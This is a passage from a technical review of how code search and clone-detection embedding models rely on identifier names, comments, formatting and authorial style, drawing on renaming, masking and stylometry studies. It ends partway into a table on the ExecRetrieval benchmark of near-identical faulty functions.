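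Roy and colleagues attribute the 0.15 to overfitting and recommend combining the weights of separately trained detectors instead. Their best combination reached an F1 of 0.61 on GPTCloneBench. But half of the pairs in that test are clones, so labeling every pair a clone would score 0.67. Reported precision was close to 0.5 for nearly all the models, so the differences in F1 mainly reflect how often each model labeled a pair a clone. Even Qwen2.5-Coder, a general coding model, had a precision of only 0.48. The non-clones were supposed to have unrelated functions, so the test pairs may need checking.

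Models do much better at search. According to the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), CodeBERT scored 84 out of 100 and UniXcoder 91 when they searched POJ-104, the source of OJClone, for solutions to problems absent from training. The score, MAP@R, is higher when a model ranks other solutions to the same problem nearer the top. Search needs no threshold, so it can't fail on new data because of a badly placed one. Bad thresholds don't explain all the detectors' failures, though, because Heinze also compared detectors across all thresholds and still found the networks weak.

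### Are names to blame?

A detector that has memorised the words used in hashing code can't use them to compare two methods that shuffle an array. A drop in performance on new functionalities is therefore consistent with memorised names, but also with memorised syntax, library calls or conventions of one dataset. Good results on new functionalities, such as those on POJ-104, don't rule out name matching, because a detector that accepts any two methods with shared names will still succeed if the new clones share names too.

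Separating these explanations requires a renaming control. Researchers would train one detector on the original names and another on neutral ones, then test each on both known and withheld functionalities. If memorised names cause the drop on withheld functionalities, the drop should be smaller for the detector trained on neutral names. Liu, Sonnekalb, Kitsios and their colleagues did not run this control. Yu and colleagues trained on abstract names, but all ten functionalities could appear in both training and testing.

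Xu and colleagues included renaming among 51 kinds of behaviour-preserving edit, but they also kept the usual splits. With all the edits combined, CodeBERT's F1 on Google Code Jam programs fell from 0.94 to 0.20. Changing how programs are written can lower F1 as much as changing what they do, which is another reason not to attribute a drop between datasets to new functionalities alone.

The closest existing test is in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, which trained detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on SemanticCloneBench before and after small edits. The change of dataset lowered ASTNN's F1 from 0.94 to 0.49 and CodeBERT's from 0.94 to 0.56. Two kinds of renaming then changed these scores by about 0.01. A third, graph-based detector lost at most 0.04. This is weak evidence that names don't matter, because the scores were already low before the renaming.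 If the detectors had memorised names from BigCloneBench during training, renaming the Stack Overflow code in SemanticCloneBench would not reveal it.

Heinze's comparison with NiCad, a conventional clone detector, offers indirect evidence. Heinze set NiCad to replace all identifiers with the same placeholder before comparing code, so it could not use names. Across the range of thresholds, it separated clones from non-clones better than the five networks on three of the four new datasets. At its standard setting it found only 2% of the clones in two of them, so it needs a much looser threshold to be useful there. NiCad also needs no training, so its advantage could come from having no functionalities to memorise as well as from ignoring names.

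## Code search after identifiers are renamed

Heinze's comparison gives only indirect evidence of the role of names, because NiCad and the neural networks differ in many other ways. A more direct experiment is to change the names in the code and measure how much worse the same model does. Researchers have done this for code search with English queries. They keep the query and the behaviour of every function the same, and record how far the right answer falls in the ranking.

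For the query "add up the even numbers in a list", function A from the opening section might become:

```python
def func_a(var_a):
    var_b = 0
    for var_c in var_a:
        if var_c % 2 == 0:
            var_b += var_c
    return var_b
```

A programmer could still recognize this as the right answer, though a little more slowly. A model that relied on the running total and the test for evenness would rank it about as high as A.

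*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), an early experiment of this kind, gave CodeBERT code with nonsense or misleading names and found that they significantly affected its performance. Later studies cover models built for search.

### C and C++ functions with new names

*CLARC* pairs 1,245 C and C++ functions from 45 GitHub repositories with English descriptions that average 85 tokens. Two language models, o3-mini and Grok 4, wrote the descriptions under instructions to leave out function and variable names. In a blind comparison of 375 of these descriptions with ones by experienced engineers, three doctoral students rated the models' versions at least as highly on average.

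The benchmark groups functions by how they depend on the rest of their project. Functions in Group 1 use only the standard library, those in Group 2 also use types defined in the project, and those in Group 3 call the project's helper functions. These are the NDCG scores for the first two groups, on a scale where a right answer scores 100 in first place and 29 in tenth.

| Model | Group 1, original names | Neutral | Random | Group 2, original names | Neutral | Random |
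|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 88.99 | 87.56 | 83.85 | 94.06 | 81.09 | 75.22 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 88.61 | 87.46 | 77.05 | 93.61 | 73.37 | 55.27 |
| OASIS | 89.08 | 87.13 | 82.33 | 91.11 | 74.79 | 67.20 |
| OpenAI's large text model | 83.57 | 74.82 | 66.60 | 85.87 | 44.20 | 32.45 |
| CodeT5+ | 64.54 | 46.44 | 34.96 | 52.97 | 19.15 | 14.42 |

These tests rename the identifiers in every candidate function, including the correct one. In Group 2, Voyage-code-3 ranked the correct function first for 86% of queries with the original names, 68% with neutral names and 57% with random names. OpenAI's model, which is not specialized for code, fell from 72% with the original names to 25% with neutral names and 19% with random names.

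Scores on ordinary code did not predict how much each model's score would fall when identifiers were renamed. In Group 2, Voyage-code-3 and Nomic Embed Code scored within half a point of each other with the original names, but about 20 points apart with random ones.

The models did more than look for the query's words in the code. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, scored only 10.5 in Group 1 and 17.8 in Group 2 with the original names. An embedding model can also connect a description to a name with a related meaning, and renaming removes that connection too.

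### Why custom types make a difference

In Group 1, Voyage-code-3 lost only 1.4 points with neutral names and 5.1 with random ones. It must have been using something besides the names that programmers chose, which is good evidence against the idea that current search models read nothing else. But what it used need not have been the function's logic. Here is one of the Group 1 functions with neutral names:

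```cpp
static bool func_a(const char var_a) {
    return ('0' <= var_a) && (var_a <= '9');
}
```

The function was originally named `IsDigit`. The query describes an input of type char, a check that the character lies between '0' and '9', and an output of type bool. The query and the renamed code share all of these details, partly because the instructions for writing queries asked for the input and output types. A model could match them without working out what the comparison does.

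In Group 2, the same instruction makes renaming more damaging. One sample query mentions a structure called OptAnc, and the matching function takes an argument of type `OptAnc*`, so renaming the type removes a rare word that the query and code share. Such words could explain BM25's higher score in Group 2 if many queries contain them.

Renaming a custom type can also remove real information. The sample function uses `OptAnc` without including its definition, so the name is one of the few clues to what the structure holds. *CLARC* attributes the losses in Group 2 to heavy reliance on type names, which is probably right. But the scores don't show how much of the loss comes from failing to read the available code, from missing definitions, or from words that the query no longer shares with the code. Queries without type names would help separate these causes.

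The creators checked whether queries written by language models had distorted the results. On descriptions written by engineers, Voyage-code-3 scored almost the same in all three groups. They published this comparison only for code with its original names, though.

They also measured how far renaming moved each function's embedding. The distance grew with the share of the text they renamed, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.76, and depended only weakly on the function's length or number of branches. They take this as evidence that surface wording drives the embeddings more than meaning does. The result shows that names matter, because an embedding that didn't depend on them would not move, but it can't show that names matter more than logic, because this analysis included no changes to the logic.

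### Helper functions and compiled code

Group 3 offers a way to test the effect of missing definitions. The benchmark has one version in which each function and its helpers are separate search results, and another that merges them into one. MRR is the better measure for comparing the two versions, because in both it depends only on the rank of the result that contains the main function. These are the scores for Voyage-code-3, multiplied by 100:

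| Helper functions | Original names | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 80.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Merged with the main function | 85.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Including the helpers' definitions adds 5 points with the original names and 27 with neutral names. One function in this group sorts strings by calling a helper named `scmp`, which compares two strings. If the helper is called `func_b` and its code is somewhere else, nothing in the main function shows how the comparison works. Descriptive names had apparently made up for definitions missing from the model's input. Storing the helpers separately also gives the model more candidates to rank, which may explain part of the difference.

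Voyage-code-3 lost 27 points when the names became neutral, even with the helpers merged in. This is stronger evidence that the model depends on names than the result for separate functions, because much more of the relevant code was available. The merged functions average about 70 lines, compared with 13 in the other two groups, so the model also had more code to process without the help of names.

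Random names usually reduce search performance more than neutral ones do. The benchmark's creators attribute this to the clues in neutral prefixes such as `func_` and `var_`. That can't be the whole explanation, because Voyage-code-3 did slightly better with random names in Group 3. Repeating the same placeholders across every candidate may also make long functions look more alike.

Compiling a function removes its names more thoroughly than renaming its identifiers does. The creators compiled the code to x86 assembly, a readable form of a processor's instructions, and to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run. In Group 1, Voyage-code-3 had an NDCG of 34.1 on assembly and 31.4 on WebAssembly, compared with 11.5 and 8.9 for OpenAI's model.

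These scores are far below the ones for random names. Random names had already removed the meaning of the original names, so the further loss must come mostly from something else. In the first two groups, the compiled versions have about six to ten times as many lines as the source code, and both models probably saw much less low-level code in training. The results for compiled code are therefore a poor measure of dependence on names, but they do show that neither model can reliably recognise a function's behaviour in every form.

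### Removing documentation as well

In *SACL*, Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025) ran a similar experiment in Python, but also removed comments and docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside functions. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with solutions. The table shows how often GIST-large, a text embedding model, ranked the right solution first.

| Text masked in every candidate | HumanEval | MBPP |
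|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.6% |
| Docstrings and comments | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Docstrings, comments and function names | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| Docstrings, comments and all function and variable names | 18.9% | 9.0% |

(The 100% follows from the average rank of 1.00 that they report for unmasked code.)

The near-perfect scores at the top are misleading, especially for HumanEval. Its queries include the first line of the function, with the function's name, and the same line appears in the right answer. Gupta and colleagues say this is why removing docstrings did so little harm there. Renaming the function then broke the exact match, so some of the fall to 54.3% comes from losing a clue that few real searches would have.

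The lowest scores are harder to justify, because these short functions often contain everything needed to identify them. One query was for a string of the whole numbers from 0 up to a given number, separated by spaces. The correct function, renamed `func_0` by masking, has one line that converts each number in the range to text and joins the results with spaces.

GIST-large ranked the correct function 18th, with a similarity score of 0.486. A wrong function, which checks whether the steps between successive numbers are all equal, scored 0.540. The masking did not change text strings, and the wrong function returns either "Linear Sequence" or "Non Linear Sequence", so these readable words may have raised its score.

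The two embedding models in the study, GIST-large and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, are general text models. The results for C and C++ suggest that such models depend on names more than models specialized for code do, so the fall from 98.6% to 9.0% may not be typical of code search. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the right function from a shortlist, and both did worse when the names and documentation were removed.

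### A preference for documented code

Masking every candidate puts them all at the same disadvantage. Real repositories are less even, since one function may have a careful docstring while the next has none. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the HumanEval test with only the right answer masked and every other function left as its programmer wrote it. These are the average ranks of the right answer, where 1 is best:

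| Text masked | GIST-large, all masked | GIST-large, only right answer masked | OpenAI small, all masked | OpenAI small, only right answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Docstrings and variable names | 1.35 | 5.18 | 2.23 | 22.48 |
| Docstrings and function names | 8.05 | 20.29 | 1.74 | 1.95 |
| All of these | 87.18 | 288.27 | 25.92 | 96.98 |

Lost information could explain why GIST-large's average rank worsened from 1 to 87, because the masking removed useful evidence from the right answer. It can't explain the further drop to 288. For a query q with right answer c*, the rank is

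$$\text{rank}(c^*)=1+\#\{c\neq c^*:\ s(q,c)>s(q,c^*)\}$$

where s is the similarity score and # counts the wrong functions that satisfy the condition. The model embeds each function separately, so the fully masked right answer has the same embedding, and the same score, in both tests. Only the scores of the wrong functions can change. On average, about 201 more of them must have scored above the right answer once they had their names and docstrings back.

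The restored text accurately described functions that do something other than what the query asked for, so a model that used it well would have scored them lower. Instead, the readable text raised many of their scores, even though it was mostly irrelevant to the query. Gupta and colleagues call this a bias towards well-documented code.

The form of the queries may have made the bias look larger. A HumanEval query includes a function's first line as well as a description, so any function with a normal name and a docstring resembles it in style. A query in plain English might favour documented code less. A model that can't interpret masked code could also reasonably prefer a documented function on a related topic. But probably few of the 201 functions were closely related to the query, and the model still had the correct function's code.

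An average rank of 288 is possible only if the search included code from outside HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. If the pool combined HumanEval with MBPP's 974 problems, random ordering would give an average rank of about 570, so GIST-large still did better than chance. The worst cases also have a large effect on an average, and 43% of the right answers were still in the top ten with everything masked.

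Masking function names hurt GIST-large more than masking variable names did, while the reverse was true for OpenAI's model. When names were masked only in the right answer, OpenAI's model ranked that answer 22nd on average without variable names and 2nd without function names. Two benchmarks that each rename a different kind of identifier could therefore rank these models in opposite orders.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that models rely on names and docstrings because of contrastive training on pairs with overlapping vocabulary. Queries and code also share vocabulary in popular benchmarks. According to *Beyond Retrieval*, CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it make up over 85% of the code in CoIR, a leading collection of code-search tests. CodeSearchNet uses a function's own docstring as the query, so the same programmer usually wrote both the query and the names in the code. A model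 can learn to match that programmer's vocabulary in training and then score well in testing by doing the same.

### When matching words is the right thing to do

A code search engine should use descriptive names because they are usually accurate. A model that does worse without them depends on them, but it doesn't necessarily make mistakes on real code.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful shared words are for code search. Its main benchmark has 1,265 descriptions of software changes from ten Python projects, and the model must find the source files each change edited. The researchers took the five rarest words that each description shared with the right file and replaced them in the description with made-up strings. Their main embedding model lost between a third and almost half of its NDCG. BM25 also did much worse, and the embedding model's lead over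 it did not grow on the Python queries. But most of the replaced words were ordinary, so the edit may have removed part of the description's meaning.

In another experiment, a language model read each description, without seeing the right files, and listed identifiers, file names and error terms that the code might contain. Adding these to the query raised BM25's NDCG by 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 1, but raised the embedding model's by only 0.03 to 0.07. With the extra words, BM25 matched or beat the embedding model on all four sets of Python queries. Adding descriptive phrases without identifiers did not have this effect.

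The embedding model may have gained less because it could already connect a description with related names. Xue and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since the projects might have been in the language model's training data. Whatever the cause, locating code in these projects depends heavily on names, and a search system that ignored them would lose useful evidence.

*Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) masks identifiers partly to stop models from succeeding by matching keywords, which is a good reason. Masking is harder to justify as a more realistic test. The paper argues that it reflects how developers search when they don't know the exact names in the code, but the code they search still contains those names. Masked code is closer to what someone finds when searching deliberately obscured programs.

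A test result shows an error by the model only if the model chooses the wrong function when the right one can be identified from its code. The number-string example meets that standard, and so do many other short functions in the same experiment. The results for functions with missing definitions do not, because even someone who understood the code perfectly might choose the wrong function.

When the query is code instead of English, a model can compare more than names. *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) used accepted solutions to contest problems as queries and measured how many of the top 50 results solved the same problem. When a language model rewrote the programs in a cleaner style and added comments, the Java score of CodeXEmbed, one of the best models, rose from 87% to 92%. Removing the comments from the rewritten programs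 lowered it to 72%.

A 20-point loss from removing comments doesn't fit Venuta and colleagues' conclusion that the best models are robust to changes in style, comments and identifiers. Renaming variables in the rewritten programs lowered scores less, especially for the stronger models, but those programs still had comments that could explain their purpose in English. The lowest-scoring rewritten programs had neither their original names nor comments.

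### Models released in 2026

The embedding models in these renaming and masking tests date from 2025 or earlier. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, released in 2026, appears in the benchmarks *ExecRetrieval* and *Beyond Retrieval*, but neither measures the effect of renaming. *Beyond Retrieval* rewords contest problems so that models can't rely on remembering them, then collects new solutions from language models, which choose the names in the code they write. Gemini Embedding 2 scored 0.434 for finding code from text, just behind the best model's 0.443. A model could get such a score with or without relying heavily on names.

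In the same benchmark, all eleven embedding models had an NDCG close to zero on short keyword queries, which averaged 19 tokens. The C and C++ tests used much longer queries that described a function's inputs, outputs and behaviour. A short query would give a model less to compare with the code itself, so renaming might do more harm to short-query searches than it did in those tests.

*Identifier-Free Code Embedding Models for Scalable Search* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3-Embedding model to match source code with decompiled code, which software reconstructs from a compiled program whose names have been stripped out. The decompiled code lacks the programmers' original names, so matching can't rely on them. Reverse engineers use such matches to work out what an unfamiliar program contains.

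## Coding style and function in embedding space

Two programmers who solve the same problem may choose different names, indent differently, comment more or less, and divide the work among functions differently, and an embedding can reflect all of these habits. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun and colleagues compared the influence of such habits with that of the program's function by checking whether a program's nearest neighbours solve the same problem or come from the same author.

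### Neighbours by problem and by author

The study covers 14 embedding models released between 2022 and 2025, four built for code and ten for general text. The researchers used every model as released, on programs in C++, Java and Python.

The function test used 3,712 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with one solution per problem in each language. For each solution, the model ranked all the solutions in the other two languages by cosine similarity. It scored a hit if the top ten included a solution to the same problem. The author test used programs from Google Code Jam, another contest, by the 50 most prolific authors in each language. Here the model ranked programs in the query's own language, and a hit meant that the top ten included another program by the same author. These are the shares of queries with a hit:

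| Model | Built for | Same author | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | Code | 0.481 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 0.323 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-4B | Text | 0.332 | 0.990 |
| Voyage-code-3 | Code | 0.471 | 0.985 |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | Code | 0.338 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Text | 0.413 | 0.942 |
| Doubao-Large | Text | 0.601 | 0.865 |
| OpenAI Ada-002 | Text | 0.933 | 0.504 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Text | 0.948 | 0.500 |
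| BGE-M3 | Text | 0.957 | 0.184 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Text | 0.952 | 0.176 |
| E5-Base | Text | 0.935 | 0.147 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | Text | 0.973 | 0.142 |
| UniXcoder | Code | 0.888 | 0.126 |

The two scores have different baselines. Random ranking would score about 0.003 for problems, because each query has only two right answers among 7,424 candidates. It would score about 0.18 for authors, because each author has dozens of programs in the pool. UniXcoder's 0.126 for problems is therefore more than 40 times chance, while Qwen3-8B's 0.323 for authors is less than twice chance.

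Across the 14 models, the two scores have a correlation of −0.932. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which models lose information about style as they get better at function. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between two groups of models, and within each group one score is a poor predictor of the other. Among the seven models with author scores above 0.88, the correlation is about 0.06. Among the other seven it is −0.73, but it nearly vanishes without Doubao-Large.

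Comparisons across model sizes give mixed evidence for a trade-off between function and author scores. As the Qwen3 models grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their function score rises from 0.942 to 0.991 and their author score falls from 0.413 to 0.323. Most of the change occurs by 4 billion. However, OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3 model scores nearly three times as high on function as the smaller one and almost the same on authors. Llama-Embed-8B is the same size as Qwen3-8B but has the opposite profile, so training probably matters more than size. The large gain that Hejlek and colleagues got from contrastive training of UniXcoder supports this.

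The two tests also don't compare function and authorship directly. They used different programs, and one matched code across languages while the other stayed within a language, so no query could return both kinds of match. A model that matches surface features may do much better at finding same-problem solutions in one language than its score here suggests. Google Code Jam would allow a direct comparison, because many people solved the same tasks. For each program, researchers could check whether the model ranks another programmer's solution to the same task above the same programmer's solution to a different task.

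Each score may also depend on unintended cues. Solutions to the same contest problem can share output text, and programs by the same author can share a personal template, which contest programmers often start from. Sun and colleagues removed scaffolding from the Codeforces programs but describe no such step for the Google Code Jam programs, so some of the near-perfect author scores may come from matching pasted code.

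### Why trained classifiers show a weaker conflict

Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict algorithm tags, such as dynamic programming, and others to predict which of 50 people wrote a Google Code Jam program. Across the 14 models, the F1 scores for the two tasks have a correlation of −0.473, about half as strong as the correlation in search. With only 14 models, a correlation at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if the scores were unrelated. The models are also not independent, since three belong to the Qwen3 family and three come from OpenAI.

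Search produces a sharper conflict because a probe can use information that barely affects the cosine. Suppose an embedding has one part for function and a separate part for style, and that the function part accounts for a share w of its squared length. If w is the same for every program, the similarity of two programs is

$$\cos(u,v)=w\,c_{\text{function}}+(1-w)\,c_{\text{style}}$$

where each c is the cosine computed on that part alone. With w = 0.1, a pair that matches only in function scores 0.1 and a pair that matches only in style scores 0.9. With w = 0.9 the scores swap. Raising the weight of one part necessarily lowers the weight of the other, whereas a probe can read either part at any weight if the signal is clear enough.

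A single embedding can hold information about both algorithm and authorship. Doubao-Large had the highest average F1 for algorithm tags, 0.52, and its average for authors was 0.92, close to the best score of 0.98. Qwen3-8B's author probe averaged 0.48, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing among 50 people. Its embeddings clearly contain information about authorship, even though authorship barely affects which programs are neighbours. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that optimising for one property "inherently compromises the other".

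The tag task may also weaken the correlation, because average tag scores ranged only from about 0.37 to 0.52, while function search scores ranged from 0.126 to 0.996.

### How far an edit moves an embedding

Sun and colleagues used controlled edits to test which details of a program affect its embedding. They took 100 short programs per language from HumanEval-X, a multilingual set of coding problems, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five ways at three strengths, producing 4,500 pairs of original and rewritten programs. Light edits change up to a third of a program's blocks, and heavy edits change more than two-thirds. The table gives the displacement, 100 × (1 − cosine), averaged over the 14 models. It is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 100 if they are at right angles.

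| Kind of edit | Example, starting from A | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | The `for` loop becomes a `while` loop | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Data and declarations | `total` starts as `int()` instead of `0` | 1.5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Formatting and renaming | `total` becomes `t`, with a new comment | 3.3 | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| Function boundaries | A helper function tests for evenness | 2.8 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
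| Dead code | An unused function appears | 3.4 | 7.5 | 17.1 |

Control-flow edits moved the embedding least in every model at every edit strength. Among heavy edits, those that added dead code or changed function boundaries moved it most, with formatting and renaming in between. But among light edits, formatting and renaming moved it most in eight of the 14 models, including all three Qwen3 models.

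The results for dead code are less surprising given how much code the edits add. If an edit only adds k blocks to a program of m blocks, the share of blocks changed is k/(m + k). In a heavy edit this share exceeds 0.66, so k must be nearly twice m, which makes the program about three times as long. Most of the text the model reads is then inert code. Because an unused helper still computes something, a large displacement in such a case is not much evidence that the model has mistaken style for function.

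The formatting-and-renaming edits combine changes that researchers usually keep separate. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), which catalogues 94 edits from 28 publications, puts spacing in one category, renaming in another, and comment changes and dead code in a third.

### Small displacements and good search

According to Sun and colleagues, models that are good at function search are less sensitive to these edits, which would explain their success. They compared the five best models at this task with the five worst. For changes to function boundaries, the average displacement was 5.5 for the best models and 11.5 for the worst.

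Individual models often don't fit this pattern. Here are some averages over all five kinds of edit and all three strengths:

| Model | Average displacement | Same-problem score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-002 | 2.5 | 0.504 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 2.9 | 0.985 |
| E5-Base | 3.5 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 0.991 |
| CodeR | 7.6 | 0.996 |
| UniXcoder | 16.4 | 0.126 |

CodeR's embeddings move three times as far as Ada-002's, yet CodeR finds a solution to the same problem for nearly twice as many queries. E5-Base's embeddings move slightly less than Qwen3-8B's, but E5-Base is far worse at finding these solutions. Across all 14 models, the correlation between average displacement and function score is about −0.5, and much of that is due to UniXcoder.

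Raw displacement is a poor guide because models spread programs out to different degrees. Like the name effect, it needs a reference, such as the distance between unrelated programs:

$$\text{relative displacement}=\frac{\text{average distance from a program to its rewrite}}{\text{average distance between unrelated programs}}$$

Sun and colleagues don't report how far apart unrelated programs are in each model's embedding space, so their results can't show whether Ada-002 or CodeR is more sensitive to edits relative to that distance. Suppose edits move one model's embeddings by 2.5 and a second model's by 7.6, while unrelated programs are 10 apart in the first and 60 apart in the second (the 10 and 60 are invented). The first model's embeddings move less, but they cover 25% of the distance to an unrelated program, against 13% for the second. Comparisons between kinds of edit within one model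 don't have this problem, because the distance between unrelated programs is the same for each kind.

### Whitespace, layout and comments

*CreativeBench* separates some of the changes that Sun and colleagues combine. It tested one model, CodeXEmbed, and compared the embedding distance produced by each edit with a partial reference, the average distance between different language models' solutions to the same task.

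| Change | Cosine distance | Share of the distance between solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One variable renamed | 0.0008 | 1% |
| Formatting only | 0.0045 | 6% |
| Short comment added | 0.0075 | 9% |
| Comments extend the text from 184 to 801 characters | 0.0333 | 41% |

Formatting moved the embedding more than five times as far as one renaming did, but one renaming is a very small edit. The effect of formatting was barely larger than the 0.0040 shift caused by changing a setting for how the model divides long inputs, with no edit to the code. Long comments had a larger effect, moving the embedding two-fifths as far as replacing the program with another model's solution would.

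Unlike whitespace, comments contain words, so they can affect search in the same way as names and should not be treated as layout. The losses that Gupta and colleagues and Venuta and colleagues measured after removing comments suggest that they have this effect.

Whitespace can also affect a model's output by changing how the tokenizer splits a name. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) tested nine language models on fixing, summarising and translating code after applying one spacing or naming rule at a time. In one example, the tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot, which doesn't change what the program does, kept `factorial` whole, and the model's translation went from wrong to right. On average, rules that changed the style of names, such as turning `sortedList` into `sorted_list`, each lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, while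 adding spaces after operators throughout Java code lowered it by 2.9 points.

The small average changes also hid changes in individual answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, about 6% of the answers to altered inputs went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers traced the effect to the models' early layers. They measured generated answers rather than similarity scores, but embedding models also begin by splitting text into tokens, so spacing could affect them in the same way.

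Models can also complete code that has very little formatting. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed all optional indentation, spaces and line breaks from code that ten language models had to complete. Performance hardly changed on average. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, solved 79.1% of the tasks with formatting and 80.0% without. Gemini 1.5 did worse when only one of these elements was missing, perhaps because partly formatted code is more unusual than code with none. The study did not measure embeddings, and a model that completes unformatted code well may still embed it differently from the formatted version.

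*Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* provides the clearest evidence that layout identifies authors. The study applied a classifier based on code2vec, adapted to take spacing and punctuation into account, to Python programs by 59 Google Code Jam contestants. The classifier identified the right author 68% of the time. Accuracy was 53% after Black, an automatic formatter, gave all the programs a uniform layout. It was 50% after a minifier removed comments and spare whitespace and shortened names, still far above the 2% expected from guessing.

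Layout therefore explains part of why these authors are recognisable, but most of the signal remains without it. Names seem to add surprisingly little, since minification removed many of them and lowered the score by only 3 points more than formatting did. The remaining clues presumably include favourite library calls and ways of structuring a solution. If the same is true of the embeddings Sun and colleagues tested, a high author score is weak evidence that they rely on names. Running a formatter over every program before the author search, and then renaming variables in a separate step, would show how much layout and names each contribute.

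### When style is the information wanted

A model that groups programs by author is a bad choice for finding equivalent code, but it may be useful to an investigator. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) say authorship analysis can help trace an attack from code left on an infected machine and settle disputes over copyright or plagiarism. They also warn that it threatens the privacy of people who contribute code anonymously. Traces of style can survive compilation, according to earlier work cited in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), which applies authorship analysis to code written by language models.

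Style can also help distinguish machine-written code from human code, though a detector may learn a peculiarity of its dataset instead. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on simple measurements of code and another on fixed CodeBERT embeddings. Both reached an AUC above 0.99, and the most useful measurements for the first included indentation and the share of blank lines. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker clues in whitespace. A classifier that used only whitespace had an average AUC of 0.60, and removing all formatting lowered their main detector's performance by only 3.5 points.

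The way Xu and Liu's team built their dataset may explain the difference. One language model summarised each human-written file, and another wrote a new file from the summary alone, so the human and machine files covered the same subjects. In a dataset without this pairing, whitespace may partly reveal where the code came from. Comments still mattered with the pairing. Without comments, the detector caught 21% of the files containing machine-written code instead of 47%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human files.

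Function can also be a shortcut when a model is trained to recognise authors. Linux developers tend to work on the same parts of the kernel for years, so a model could match two changes by one person just because both concern networking. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained UniXcoder to recognise authors from their changes to the kernel. Their method can counter this shortcut by restricting each training batch to one part of the kernel, so that the non-matching examples share its vocabulary. These examples are hard negatives of the opposite kind to C, because they have similar subjects but different authors.

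On pairs of changes by developers who were not in the training data, the model reached an AUC of 0.907 from code alone and 0.932 with the messages describing each change. Ravich and Fire also applied their method to PHP's history, which includes two malicious changes that an attacker submitted in 2021 under the names of trusted maintainers. Without any training on PHP, the model placed both in the most suspicious 1.03% of 26,680 changes, so a reviewer would still have had to read about 275 changes to find them.

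## Near-identical code that behaves differently

The reverse of a renaming test makes one small edit that changes what the code does but keeps its names and layout, like the edit that turns A into C. In the four-way test, such pairs share names but not function.

A model that ignores names completely can still fail this test. Replacing the names in A and C with the same neutral ones still leaves one difference between the programs, a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. An embedding has to reflect how that character changes the result.

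Bug fixes often change what code does while leaving most of its text the same. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) found high cosine similarity between buggy code and its corrected version. In an example from *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, a security patch replaced a "greater than or equal" version check with a test for exact equality, and the code before and after the patch had a similarity score of 0.96. The paper treats high similarity between a vulnerable function and its patched version as a warning that some risk may remain. But a good one-line fix also produces nearly identical code, so the score can't show whether the fix worked.

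### Six kinds of fault

*ExecRetrieval*, which Kapoor and Khan published in September 2026, tests whether code search can tell correct functions from nearly identical faulty ones. Each of its 939 Python tasks has an English description, a correct function that passes all of its tests, and four faulty versions (three in one case) that each fail at least one test. The search pool contains all 4,694 functions.

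GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of the functions and was told to make each faulty version with a single targeted edit. The table shows the six kinds of edit applied to A, except for the last, because A has no special case to remove.

| Kind of edit | Example | Share of faulty versions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | `total += n` becomes `total -= n` | 22.8% |
| Boundary off by one | `in numbers` becomes `in numbers[1:]`, which skips the first item | 17.3% |
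| Swapped arguments | `n % 2` becomes `2 % n` | 17.3% |
| Off by one | `total = 0` becomes `total = 1` | 17.1% |
| Wrong comparison | `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | 16.4% |
| Missing edge-case check | An opening line such as `if n < 2: return 1` disappears | 8.8% |

The median edit changes a single character, and it can affect the result for only one input. One task asks for the smallest power of two that is at least n. A faulty version changes the opening check from `n < 2` to `n <= 2`, so it returns 1 instead of 2 when n is 2 but is correct for every other positive number.

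### Finding the group but not the right member

One of the tasks, `lowest_set_bit`, is to compute the value of the last 1 in a whole number's binary form. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, that value is 4. A common way to compute this in Python is `n & -n`, which keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both n and −n. If a programmer typed `|` instead of `&`, the result for 12 would be −4, but every name would stay the same.

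For this task's query, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct function and its four faulty versions as the top five of 4,694 programs, but it placed the correct function fourth, behind three of the faulty ones.

The same thing happened across the benchmark. These are the shares of queries for which a passing function came first, in the top three or in the top ten:

| Method | First | Top three | Top ten |
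|---|---|---|---|
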